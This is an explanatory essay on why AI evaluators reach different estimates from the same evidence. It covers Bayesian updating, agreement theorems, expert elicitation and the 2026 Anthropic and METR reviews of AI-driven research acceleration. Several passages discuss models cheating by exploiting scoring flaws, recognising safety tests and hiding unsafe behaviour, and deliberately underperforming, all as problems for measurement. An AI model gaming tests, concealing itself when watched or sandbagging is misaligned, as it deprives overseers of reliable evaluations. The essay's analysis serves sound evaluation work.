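Capability tests have a similar problem when a model cheats, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR published a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust, and the two larger ones are far above its 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

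If Ana and Ben had both expected 20 hours, and Ana accepted the lowest figure while Ben accepted the middle one, the same runs would have lowered her estimate and raised his.

Evaluators can draw different conclusions from the same test result if they use different rules for scoring cheating. In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly in 30, cheating in 40 and failing in 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if evaluators leave those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Each rule depends on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Repeating the same tasks would make all three figures more precise but would not show which assumption is right.

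The best rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats depends partly on what the evaluator is estimating. Someone who wants to know whether a company can rely on the model's work has good reason to count cheating as failure. Someone worried about sabotage may see the same runs as evidence of bad dispositions, so their estimate of deployment risk could rise even as their estimate of the model's time horizon falls.

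### Evidence that could restore identification

Ana and Ben need evidence that would look different if the checkpoint were safe than if it were unsafe and recognised the test. They could get it from a test that is harder to recognise, perhaps one built from records of real use. Suppose an unsafe model that always recognises the old test would recognise the new one only half the time. It would then get a flawless result with probability 0.5, compared with 0.95 for a safe model. Five flawless results on the new test would lower Ana's estimate from 2.4% to 0.1% and Ben's from 18% to 0.9%.

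This works only if they agree that the new test is harder to recognise. If Ben thinks such a model would still recognise it 95% of the time, the same five results lower his estimate only to 15%, and they end up disagreeing about the new test as they did about the first.

They could also measure r directly by training models to behave badly in known ways and counting how many pass the test. Suppose Ana's prior for r is Beta(1, 9) and Ben's is Beta(9, 1), whose means match their original estimates of 10% and 90%. The table shows where their estimates for checkpoint 1 would settle after many flawless results on the second safety test.

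| Deliberately unsafe models tested | Number that recognised the test | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.4% | 18% |
| 20 | 2 | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| 200 | 20 | 2.4% | 3.3% |

Here Ana and Ben converge because they now have evidence about the quantity they disagreed about. But the calculation assumes that the deliberately trained models are representative of unsafe models. If ordinary training produces unsafe models that hide better than these do, the measured r is too low, and both evaluators will be too confident. Ben can reasonably give such results less weight than Ana does.

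In Suen's model, an independent measurement of the bias would be enough to determine the safety level. If Ana and Ben know that safety and bias add up to 80, and then learn that the bias is 20, they can conclude that the safety level is 60. To deal with cheating, evaluators can close the shortcut and run the task again, but the model may find another shortcut, and the repaired task may be harder or easier than the original.

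Letting evaluators choose their own tests doesn't solve the problem by itself. Acemoglu and colleagues note that people who can influence what information they receive may learn more, but the basic confusion remains unless the new information restores identification. If the model is changing, new information has to keep restoring it. A measurement of r from models based on checkpoint 1 is only indirect evidence about checkpoint 3, so if Ana and Ben disagree about how much training has improved the model's ability to recognise tests, their estimates can diverge again.

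## Does exchanging estimates and evidence close the gap?

Ana and Ben often disagree because each has evidence that the other lacks. They could share their estimates or the evidence itself. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that honest Bayesians who start from the same prior cannot keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge between them. AI evaluators rarely meet these conditions, and they can come to agree after talking without having learned anything.

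### Aumann's agreement theorem

In the earlier case, Ana and Ben both start at 20% for checkpoint 1 and test it separately. A pass raises Ana's estimate to 67%, and a fail lowers Ben's to 5%. They then tell each other only these two numbers. Ana knows that Ben started at 20% and that only a fail would have lowered his estimate to 5%, so she can infer his result, and Ben can infer hers in the same way. Both now estimate 31%, the same as if they had swapped test logs.

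Aumann's theorem has three premises:

- Ana and Ben have a common prior. Before either received any private information, they gave the same probability to every possible state of the world.
- Each updates on their own information by Bayes' rule and reports the result honestly.
- Their current estimates are common knowledge. Each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

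If all three hold, the estimates must be equal. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson points out that neither person needs to know what sort of evidence the other has, because the common prior covers that too.

Hearing each other's estimates once is not enough to give evaluators common knowledge of them. In an example adapted from a standard one, the developer used one of nine equally likely training recipes, and only recipes 3 and 4 produce the capability. Ana's records show whether the recipe was among 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben's show whether it was among 1–4, among 5–8, or was recipe 9. The developer actually used recipe 1.

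| Announcement | Effect on the listener |
|---|---|
| Ana: 33% | Ben can rule out 7–9, but he already knew that, so he stays at 50% |
| Ben: 50% | Ana can rule out 5–9, but she already knew that, so she stays at 33% |
| Ana: still 33% | Ben rules out recipe 4, because Ana would now be certain of it, and moves to 33% |

After two announcements, Ana and Ben knew each other's estimates but still disagreed. Ben didn't yet know that his 50% had left Ana's estimate unchanged. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied this kind of repeated exchange, which always ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite.

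Evaluators who agree on an estimate may still be leaving out most of what they know. Suppose a safety filter works only if its version matches the checkpoint's. Ana knows the checkpoint is version A, Ben knows the filter is version B, and each thinks the other component is equally likely to be either version. Both put the chance of failure at 50%, so they learn nothing from exchanging estimates, however many times they do it. If they exchanged their evidence, they would see that the versions don't match and the filter will fail.

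### How long the conversation takes

Aaronson expected to find that real people disagree because a full exchange would take absurdly long. He found the opposite. For two people to end up within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need a number of announcements of the order of

1/(δε²),

however much evidence each of them has. Messages of two bits each are enough.

The limit exists because a listener who combines the speaker's estimate with their own evidence ends up at least as accurate as the speaker. On average, the listener's squared error is lower by the squared difference between the two estimates. The squared error of a probability can't exceed 1, so large differences can persist for only a limited number of announcements. If Ana and Ben want to be within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, the formula gives 1,000 announcements, and getting within 5 points takes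 four times as many. These are worst-case figures, and one exchange was enough in the network test.

Larger groups can reach agreement even if some members never speak to each other, but the limit rises with the square of the number of links between the two most distant members. If a developer talks to a testing group and the testing group talks to a panel of forecasters, the limit is four times what it would be if all three talked to each other.

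Calculating the estimates is harder than exchanging them. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power takes time that grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he concedes is impractical. But the running time does not grow with the amount of evidence, and he concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. That is a reason to look again at people's priors as a possible barrier.

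Ana can also check one of the theory's predictions. When she announces 67%, before she hears from Ben, she should expect his reply to average 67%. There is a 57% chance that his attempt passed and he will say 94%, and a 43% chance that it failed and he will say 31%. She shouldn't expect him to move only a little way towards her out of respect for her judgement. If she can predict that his estimate will still be lower than hers after he hears it, at least one of the theory's premises is false.

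### When priors differ

Suppose Ben's prior is 5%, so his failed attempt lowers his estimate to 1.2%. If Ana and Ben know each other's priors, they can still infer each other's results. Ana's estimate then falls from 67% to 31%, and Ben's rises from 1.2% to 8.6%. The gap in log odds shrinks from 5.14 to 1.56, which is the gap between their priors. Exchanging more test results will not reduce it further. Their estimates can be common knowledge and still differ, because their priors differ.

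The exchange goes wrong if Ana assumes that Ben shares her prior. Someone who started at 20% would report 1.2% after two failed attempts, so she infers that there were two and lowers her estimate to 9%. She and Ben now seem to agree, but only because she has treated his lower prior as evidence from a test that nobody ran.

### Should rational people share a prior?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that people should usually have the same prior, because some ways of acquiring a prior are less rational than others. For example, if Ana learned that someone had just used a brain probe to change her prior at random, she would want to undo the change.

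Hanson defines a pre-prior as the beliefs a person would have before knowing which prior they or anyone else would get. He requires that a person's pre-prior, once updated on who got which prior, match the prior the person actually has. Suppose a coin toss gave Ana the 20% prior and Ben the 5% one, and would have swapped them if it had landed the other way. Ana's pre-prior must then give the capability a probability of 20% if the coin landed as it did and 5% if it landed the other way. But the coin has nothing to do with the model, so the probability should be the same either way. Both requirements can hold only if the two priors are equal. To keep a prior that differs from Ben's, Ana has to believe that hers had a special origin that linked it to the facts and that his didn't. Hanson finds this hard to reconcile with how people normally acquire priors, such as through genes or culture.

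Aaronson makes a related argument, which he credits partly to Hanson and Tyler Cowen. He argues that two people with different priors had the same prior before something, perhaps a teacher or a career, made them differ, so their current priors are actually posteriors based on different experiences. Any remaining difference might have to be in their genes, and Aaronson asks how confident anyone should be in an opinion if they would have held the opposite one with different genes.

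Many people reject the conclusion. A commenter on Hanson's post had thought Bayesianism didn't specify where priors come from. Nielsen and Stewart don't think rational people have to agree even on what is possible, which is a much weaker requirement than sharing a prior. A critic can also object that nobody ever held the beliefs in the pre-prior, and that it isn't obvious why they should constrain anyone. Even if Ana and Ben accept Hanson's argument, they still have to decide which prior to share.

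Aaronson's point about experience is the most useful part of this dispute for evaluators. Ana's 20% might come from years of watching models train, and Ben's 5% from years of watching attacks fail. This experience is evidence, and though neither could write all of it down, they can exchange some of it whether or not rationality requires a common prior.

Other premises also fail. Aaronson notes that people have self-serving biases and may not report their opinions candidly or trust others to do so. A developer benefits commercially from a low risk estimate. An outside evaluator may be unable to share what it has seen, as when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment.

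### Old estimates of a new checkpoint

By the time Ben reads Ana's estimate, the developer may have trained another checkpoint. In *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State*, Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023) study people who track a changing quantity by combining a private signal with their neighbours' most recent estimates. In their model, everyone knows who observes whom and how accurate each person's signals are. A Bayesian takes a weighted average of the signal and the neighbours' estimates, with weights that stay the same over time.

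The paper gives an example with a perfectly informed source, many media outlets and a public that sees only what the outlets report. AI evaluators could be in a similar situation. Suppose the developer tells many testing groups, in confidence, the exact capability level of the previous checkpoint. Each group then tests the new checkpoint and publishes an estimate. If training typically moves the level by 1 point and each test is typically off by 2 points, a group's best estimate is a fifth of the way from the old level to its own test score.

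If the level rises from 50 to 52, the published estimates average 50.4. A forecaster who reads a thousand of them can average away the test noise but will still be 1.6 points too low, because every group gives the old level the same weight.

Now suppose half of the groups have a better test, typically off by only 1 point. Their best estimate is halfway between the old level and their score, so their estimates average 51. The forecaster has two different mixtures of the same two levels:

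51 = 0.5 × new + 0.5 × old

50.4 = 0.2 × new + 0.8 × old.

Solving these equations gives 52 for the new level and 50 for the old one. The solution puts a negative weight on the groups with the worse test because the forecaster uses their estimates to work out how much old information to subtract.

Dasaratha and colleagues prove that this works in a large class of random networks if people have many neighbours whose signals include at least two levels of accuracy. The variance of each person's error about the previous state then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the network. If all signals are equally accurate and the network is symmetric, some error remains however many neighbours each person has. Differences in people's positions in the network are a poor substitute for differences in the accuracy of their signals. In some networks, making one person's signal less accurate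 leaves everyone better off, because the others can use that person's estimates to filter out old information.

The table applies the paper's formulas to an evaluator whose own test is typically off by 2 points, in a very large group where everyone sees everyone else's last estimate.

| Information used | Typical error | Typical gap between two such evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests only | 1.25 points | 1.4 points |
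| Own latest test and others' last estimates, all tests equally accurate | 1.13 points | 0.9 points |
| Own latest test and others' last estimates, tests of differing accuracy | 0.89 points | 0.6 points |

When all the tests are equally accurate, exchanging estimates narrows the gap between evaluators by about a third but reduces their error by only a tenth. Judging the exchange by how closely the evaluators agree would therefore greatly overstate how well it worked.

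The forecaster's subtraction also magnifies test noise, so it needs many evaluators. In the example, it beats averaging the better groups' estimates only if there are at least eight groups of each kind, and probably fewer groups than that test any one checkpoint today. The forecaster wouldn't need the subtraction if the groups published their latest scores alongside their estimates. The scores contain no old information, so their average would be close to 52.

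### Deference and double counting

Ben might also move towards Ana's estimate just because he trusts her. Suppose that after each exchange, Ana and Ben both move a quarter of the way towards the other's last number. The gap halves every time, and their original 67% and 5% converge on 36%. This would happen whatever evidence they had, even if they had made the numbers up. Morris DeGroot's 1974 model of learning in networks is based on this kind of repeated averaging.

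Exchanging information can move both estimates outside the range where they began. If both attempts had passed, Ana and Ben would each have reached 67% on their own. Once each learned of the other's pass, both estimates would rise to 94%, because two passes are stronger evidence than one. If they only adopted each other's estimates, they would stay at 67%.

Deference leads to double counting when someone treats the resulting estimates as independent. Suppose two organisations that have run no tests adopt Ana's 67% and publish it as their own. A government adviser who started at 20% sees three estimates of 67% and takes them for three separate passes. The adviser's estimate rises to 99.2%, although all three estimates rest on the same test.

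Dasaratha and colleagues find that ignoring such overlaps does more harm when the quantity is changing. People who use simple averaging rules can still learn the true value of a fixed quantity if they have enough neighbours. But when the quantity changes, their neighbours' estimates all contain the same outdated information, and naive readers add it in instead of subtracting it.

### Combining estimates that still differ

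A decision-maker may need one number while the evaluators still disagree. Suppose Ana gives checkpoint 1 a 20% chance of having the capability, and Ben gives it 2%. Averaging the probabilities gives 11%. Averaging their log odds, −1.39 and −3.89, gives −2.64, which is a probability of 6.7%.

Averaging the probabilities makes sense if the decision-maker thinks that one evaluator understands the world correctly and that each is equally likely to be the one who does. Averaging the log odds treats the two estimates as equally reliable measurements of the strength of the evidence, with errors that are equally likely to raise or lower the log odds.

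Averaging log odds and averaging probabilities respond differently to new evidence. Suppose checkpoint 1 passes a test and both evaluators accept a likelihood ratio of 8. Ana's estimate rises to 67% and Ben's to 14%. With log odds, the combined estimate is 36% whether the decision-maker averages before or after the test. With probabilities, it is 50% if the decision-maker averages before the test and 40% if they average after. The results differ because Ana thought a pass more likely than Ben did, so the pass is evidence for her view and her estimate should now get more weight than his.

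Averaging log odds gives extreme estimates a lot of influence. If Ben said 0.001% instead of 2%, the average of the probabilities would fall only from 11% to 10%, but the log-odds average would fall from 6.7% to 0.16%. If he said zero, the log-odds average would be zero whatever Ana thought.

Neither rule can produce a figure outside the range of the evaluators' estimates, so both can be badly wrong when evaluators share a prior but have independent evidence. In that case, the correct method is to multiply the prior odds by both likelihood ratios, and the answer depends on the prior. If Ana and Ben both started at 1%, their estimates of 20% and 2% combine to 34%. If they both started at 20%, Ana's evidence left her estimate unchanged, and the combined estimate is Ben's 2%.

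With enough shared evidence, the choice of weights stops mattering. In *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, Stewart and Nielsen consider a finite number of priors that all give zero probability to the same events, together with every weighted average of them. They show that, under some further conditions, the probabilities updated from these priors and averages all converge as shared evidence grows, even if the evidence is itself uncertain.

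### Delphi rounds and risk models

Several research groups have used more structured exchanges to estimate AI risk. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates separately, receive feedback on the group's answers, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in three rounds. Experts' ratings of a whole risk show how much they disagree, but not which of their assumptions differ.

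A variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to keep experts from agreeing out of deference. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and let the experts share evidence. They don't have to reach a consensus, because the organisers combine their final estimates mathematically.

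Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, feed such estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the ones leading to it. For a cyberattack, the inputs include the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each step, and the damage. The simplified version below uses invented figures for Ana and Ben.

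| Input | Ana | Ben | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups attempting the attack | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 3.2% | 1.25 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.8 million | 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | $80 million | $10 million | 7.8 |

The number of groups accounts for two thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Ana and Ben would therefore learn little from a better hacking test and more from data on criminal groups. If nobody has such data, they will be unable to settle their disagreement, even though they will know exactly where it lies. Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to document the evidence and assumptions behind their estimates, which would help Ana and Ben see why their figures for the number of groups differ.

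Murray and colleagues combine experts' estimates by repeatedly picking one expert at random and using all of that expert's inputs. In this example, that gives an average of $45 million a year. Averaging each input separately and then multiplying would give $36 million, which is lower because the same expert gave all the higher figures.

Comparing evaluators' answers to baseline and conditional questions can also show whether they disagree about the existing risk or about how much AI would add. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several specified capabilities.

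Evaluators may still be answering different questions after a risk is broken into small steps. In a comment on the forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, someone who builds these risk models says that experts often interpret even very narrow steps differently.

### Human experts and language models

For the ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. The researchers checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average also reported wider uncertainty. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts hardly allowed for their colleagues' disagreement. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for an attack without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

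The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the same estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, which also lowered the estimate of total risk. The five simulated experts varied less than the human ones, but they were all the same model, so they can't be counted as five independent opinions.

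How closely a language model's estimates match human ones also depends on which humans the researchers choose. Murray and colleagues describe an earlier test in which a model's estimates closely matched those of one of two expert groups. They also want to check estimates against real results, and hope to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers.

Experts may need a month of part-time work to complete one risk model, and the developer may release a new checkpoint in that time. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) suggests that language models could produce estimates fast enough to keep up with changing threats and cheaply enough to cover thousands of inputs.

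Murray and colleagues also reduce the work by asking experts about hypothetical AI models that can solve all benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Evaluators who accept the network then need only a benchmark score for each new checkpoint. This stops working once models can solve every task, because all later checkpoints get the same risk estimate.

It also relies on the score reflecting what the model can do. Testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model may deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added the probability of an understated score to their networks, it would outweigh every other input, because an understated score would make all their risk estimates too low at once. Ana and Ben could agree on every other number and still disagree widely about that probability.

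## What happened when a developer and an outside evaluator judged the same models?

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the danger from its own models. METR then reviewed two of those ratings, one using only Anthropic's internal report and the other with access to much more of the company's data. Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they agreed less about whether the models had crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

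### Anthropic's August ratings

Anthropic published its Risk Report on 14 August. In its reviews, METR refers to the models covered by the report as the 15 July models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised two of its four ratings, though neither went above "low". One of them, for misalignment in high-stakes settings, rose from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions where the damage could be severe.

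The other was for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had discovered a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, after missing it for eleven months. The models had not changed, but Anthropic now knew its safeguards had been weaker than it thought.

The rating for automated research and development was also "low". ai.rud.is describes this as unchanged, but METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February report gives the earlier rating as "very low", so it probably went up too. Anthropic was less confident in the rating than before, and its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

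Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for this risk. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

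In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This is a lower bound, so it doesn't conflict with the August statement.

### The October review

On 20 October, METR published its first review of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they agreed that the risk was low but questioned Anthropic's methodology.

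Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says it changed some wording and other minor points during Anthropic's checks, but none of its conclusions.

If a company would veto only critical reviews, a favourable review is no less informative, because it would have appeared anyway. But a critical review might never appear, or the reviewers might soften it to get it published. METR's statement about its conclusions helps with the worry about softening for this review, but readers can't know about reviews that a company has blocked.

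### Two versions of the August report

On 5 November, METR published two more documents, based on far greater access. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the 15 July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic had given METR a private version of the August report that was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

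Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

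When the public version came out, thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming information that it could have withheld. His praise depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it". The public version left out the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2, which is the kind of omission he had in mind, although Anthropic did show that sentence to an outside evaluator.

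### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's other November document assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Four METR researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, who quotes METR's report at length, they received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. The researchers didn't ask to run the unreleased models themselves, so they relied on Anthropic's measurements.

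METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It based this range on its judgement of all the evidence, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

The statistical part of the evidence was narrower, consisting of a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

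The index alone gives only modest support for a doubling of growth. If the published interval comes from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that growth at least doubled is 37% with the curve centred on 1.9 and 56% with it centred on the middle of the interval. The alternative assumptions about task difficulty would widen the curve.

METR then estimated how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. Its figure of about 80% is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought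 hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Staff also estimated their own productivity in informal polls on the company's Slack. On average, they said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training run, so individual productivity can grow much more than the company's rate of progress.

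### Anthropic's response and the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. METR published its October review, which was based on a single document, without redactions. Its November assessment was much better informed, but the public version lacked most of the key evidence.

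Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

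Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of rapid self-improvement who thought the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

The sceptic is right about the public evidence, because a reader who sees only the benchmark analysis can't rule out a speed-up of 1.1. But METR's change of mind is also evidence, because its team, according to thezvi, had not expected substantial acceleration. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, explains why a large speed-up would be surprising. Research tends to have diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have to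 grow remarkably fast. If people with that view moved to an estimate of 2 after seeing the private data, the data probably supported a higher estimate.

The weight this deserves depends on how much the reader trusts METR. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have given it free access to their models. An evaluator in this position might hesitate to publish something that would end its access. In this case, METR did publish its criticism that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

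Anthropic's commercial interests don't clearly favour a high or a low estimate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and faster research might attract investors, but crossing a safety threshold brings obligations and bad publicity.

### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, uses the company's documents to trace how Anthropic changed its position within days. In an amended prospectus for the share sale, Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, but that the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November, in a second amendment to the prospectus, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

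Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true. The system card is about one model, whereas Anthropic based the determination in the prospectus on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

### Earlier reviews and other evaluators

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing the unredacted text. It found that the second version generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve it in places.

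In its 8 May review of Anthropic's February report on automated R&D, METR accepted the estimate but rejected the argument for it. METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

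METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It also considered other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. Those tests made METR's agreement partly independent. In November, by contrast, almost all of METR's information came from Anthropic, so an error in the company's records could have misled them both.

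Anthropic also planned to revise the February report in response, and METR assessed the expected changes in a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The review notes that the report still relied substantially on internal evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR also assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release and published a summary. METR planned to start assessing whole companies periodically instead of single models. These assessments don't become obsolete with every new checkpoint, but they require much more access because they have to cover unreleased models.

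Evaluators have also disagreed about what Anthropic's published figures mean. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implied coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

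A simple formula (not Kwa's model) shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power α, with everything else held constant. Eight times as much code then doubles output if α is 1/3 but raises it by only about 50% if α is 0.2, and α can't be determined from the code count.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a similar question about another of Anthropic's claims. Its author thinks AI was very unlikely to be helping as much as if every employee did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. Anthropic hadn't made clear what "4x" meant, so a smaller effect could still be consistent with its claim.

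### Where did the gap come from?

The table shows what Anthropic and METR said about the doubling threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Evaluator | Models or period covered | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, in public | 15 July models | Below 2 |
| August | Anthropic, in private | 15 July models | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| 5 November | METR | 15 July models | Plausibly crossed |
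| 5 November | METR | Pace of progress in October | About 2, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Expected future models and overall pace | Crossed |

For the July models, Anthropic's private statement was closer to METR's than to its own public one. The private statement and METR's might reflect the same belief. Suppose two evaluators both put the speed-up at 1.9, with a typical error of 20%, so each thinks there is a 40% chance that it exceeds 2. One could describe that belief as "not yet by a factor of 2" and the other as "plausibly crossed". Anthropic thought its figure was more likely too high than too low, but even with a central estimate of 1.8 the chance is 30%, which many people would call plausible.

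METR calculated the 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's own report, so METR's extra evidence doesn't explain all of the disagreement. METR's assessment of what might slow down Anthropic's progress did change several times as it received more detailed information, but METR hasn't said how far the extra evidence moved its estimate for the July models.

Some of the gap may come from how people define the threshold. If only the speed-up caused by AI counts, as in Rodriguez's description, METR's October figures may not reach it. A pace of 2 times the old rate, with 80% of the increase due to AI, gives a speed-up from AI of

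1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8.

AI's share alone would double the old pace only if the overall pace reached 2.25 times the old rate. But AI tools may already have been helping during METR's earlier comparison period. If they had made research 15% faster then, 1.8 times that pace would be about 2.1 times the pace with no AI. Cotra read METR's report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its published review, the METR team called this only "plausible" for July.

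But definitions can't explain why METR and Anthropic agreed about the risk. The two organizations could agree that the July models posed a low risk and still disagree about the threshold, because the threshold is meant as an early warning, which is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

Newer models account for another part of the gap. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, whose training finished in July, August–September and September–October. New unreleased models are also the reason METR's 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. If the 1.7 had described the nine months to July and the 1.9 the whole year to October, progress in the last three months would have been about 2.5 times the old rate. But three models are a small sample, and both figures are well within METR's interval. Progress may have sped up after July, or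 it may have been faster all along and only become apparent with the new models.

The causes of Anthropic's change from "not yet" in August to "met" in November are just as hard to separate. By November, Anthropic had newer models and METR had shown it a long report. Anthropic also based the November determination on expected progress, whereas its August statement was about the speed-up so far. It has not said whether it would have made the same decision in August if it had used expected progress then.

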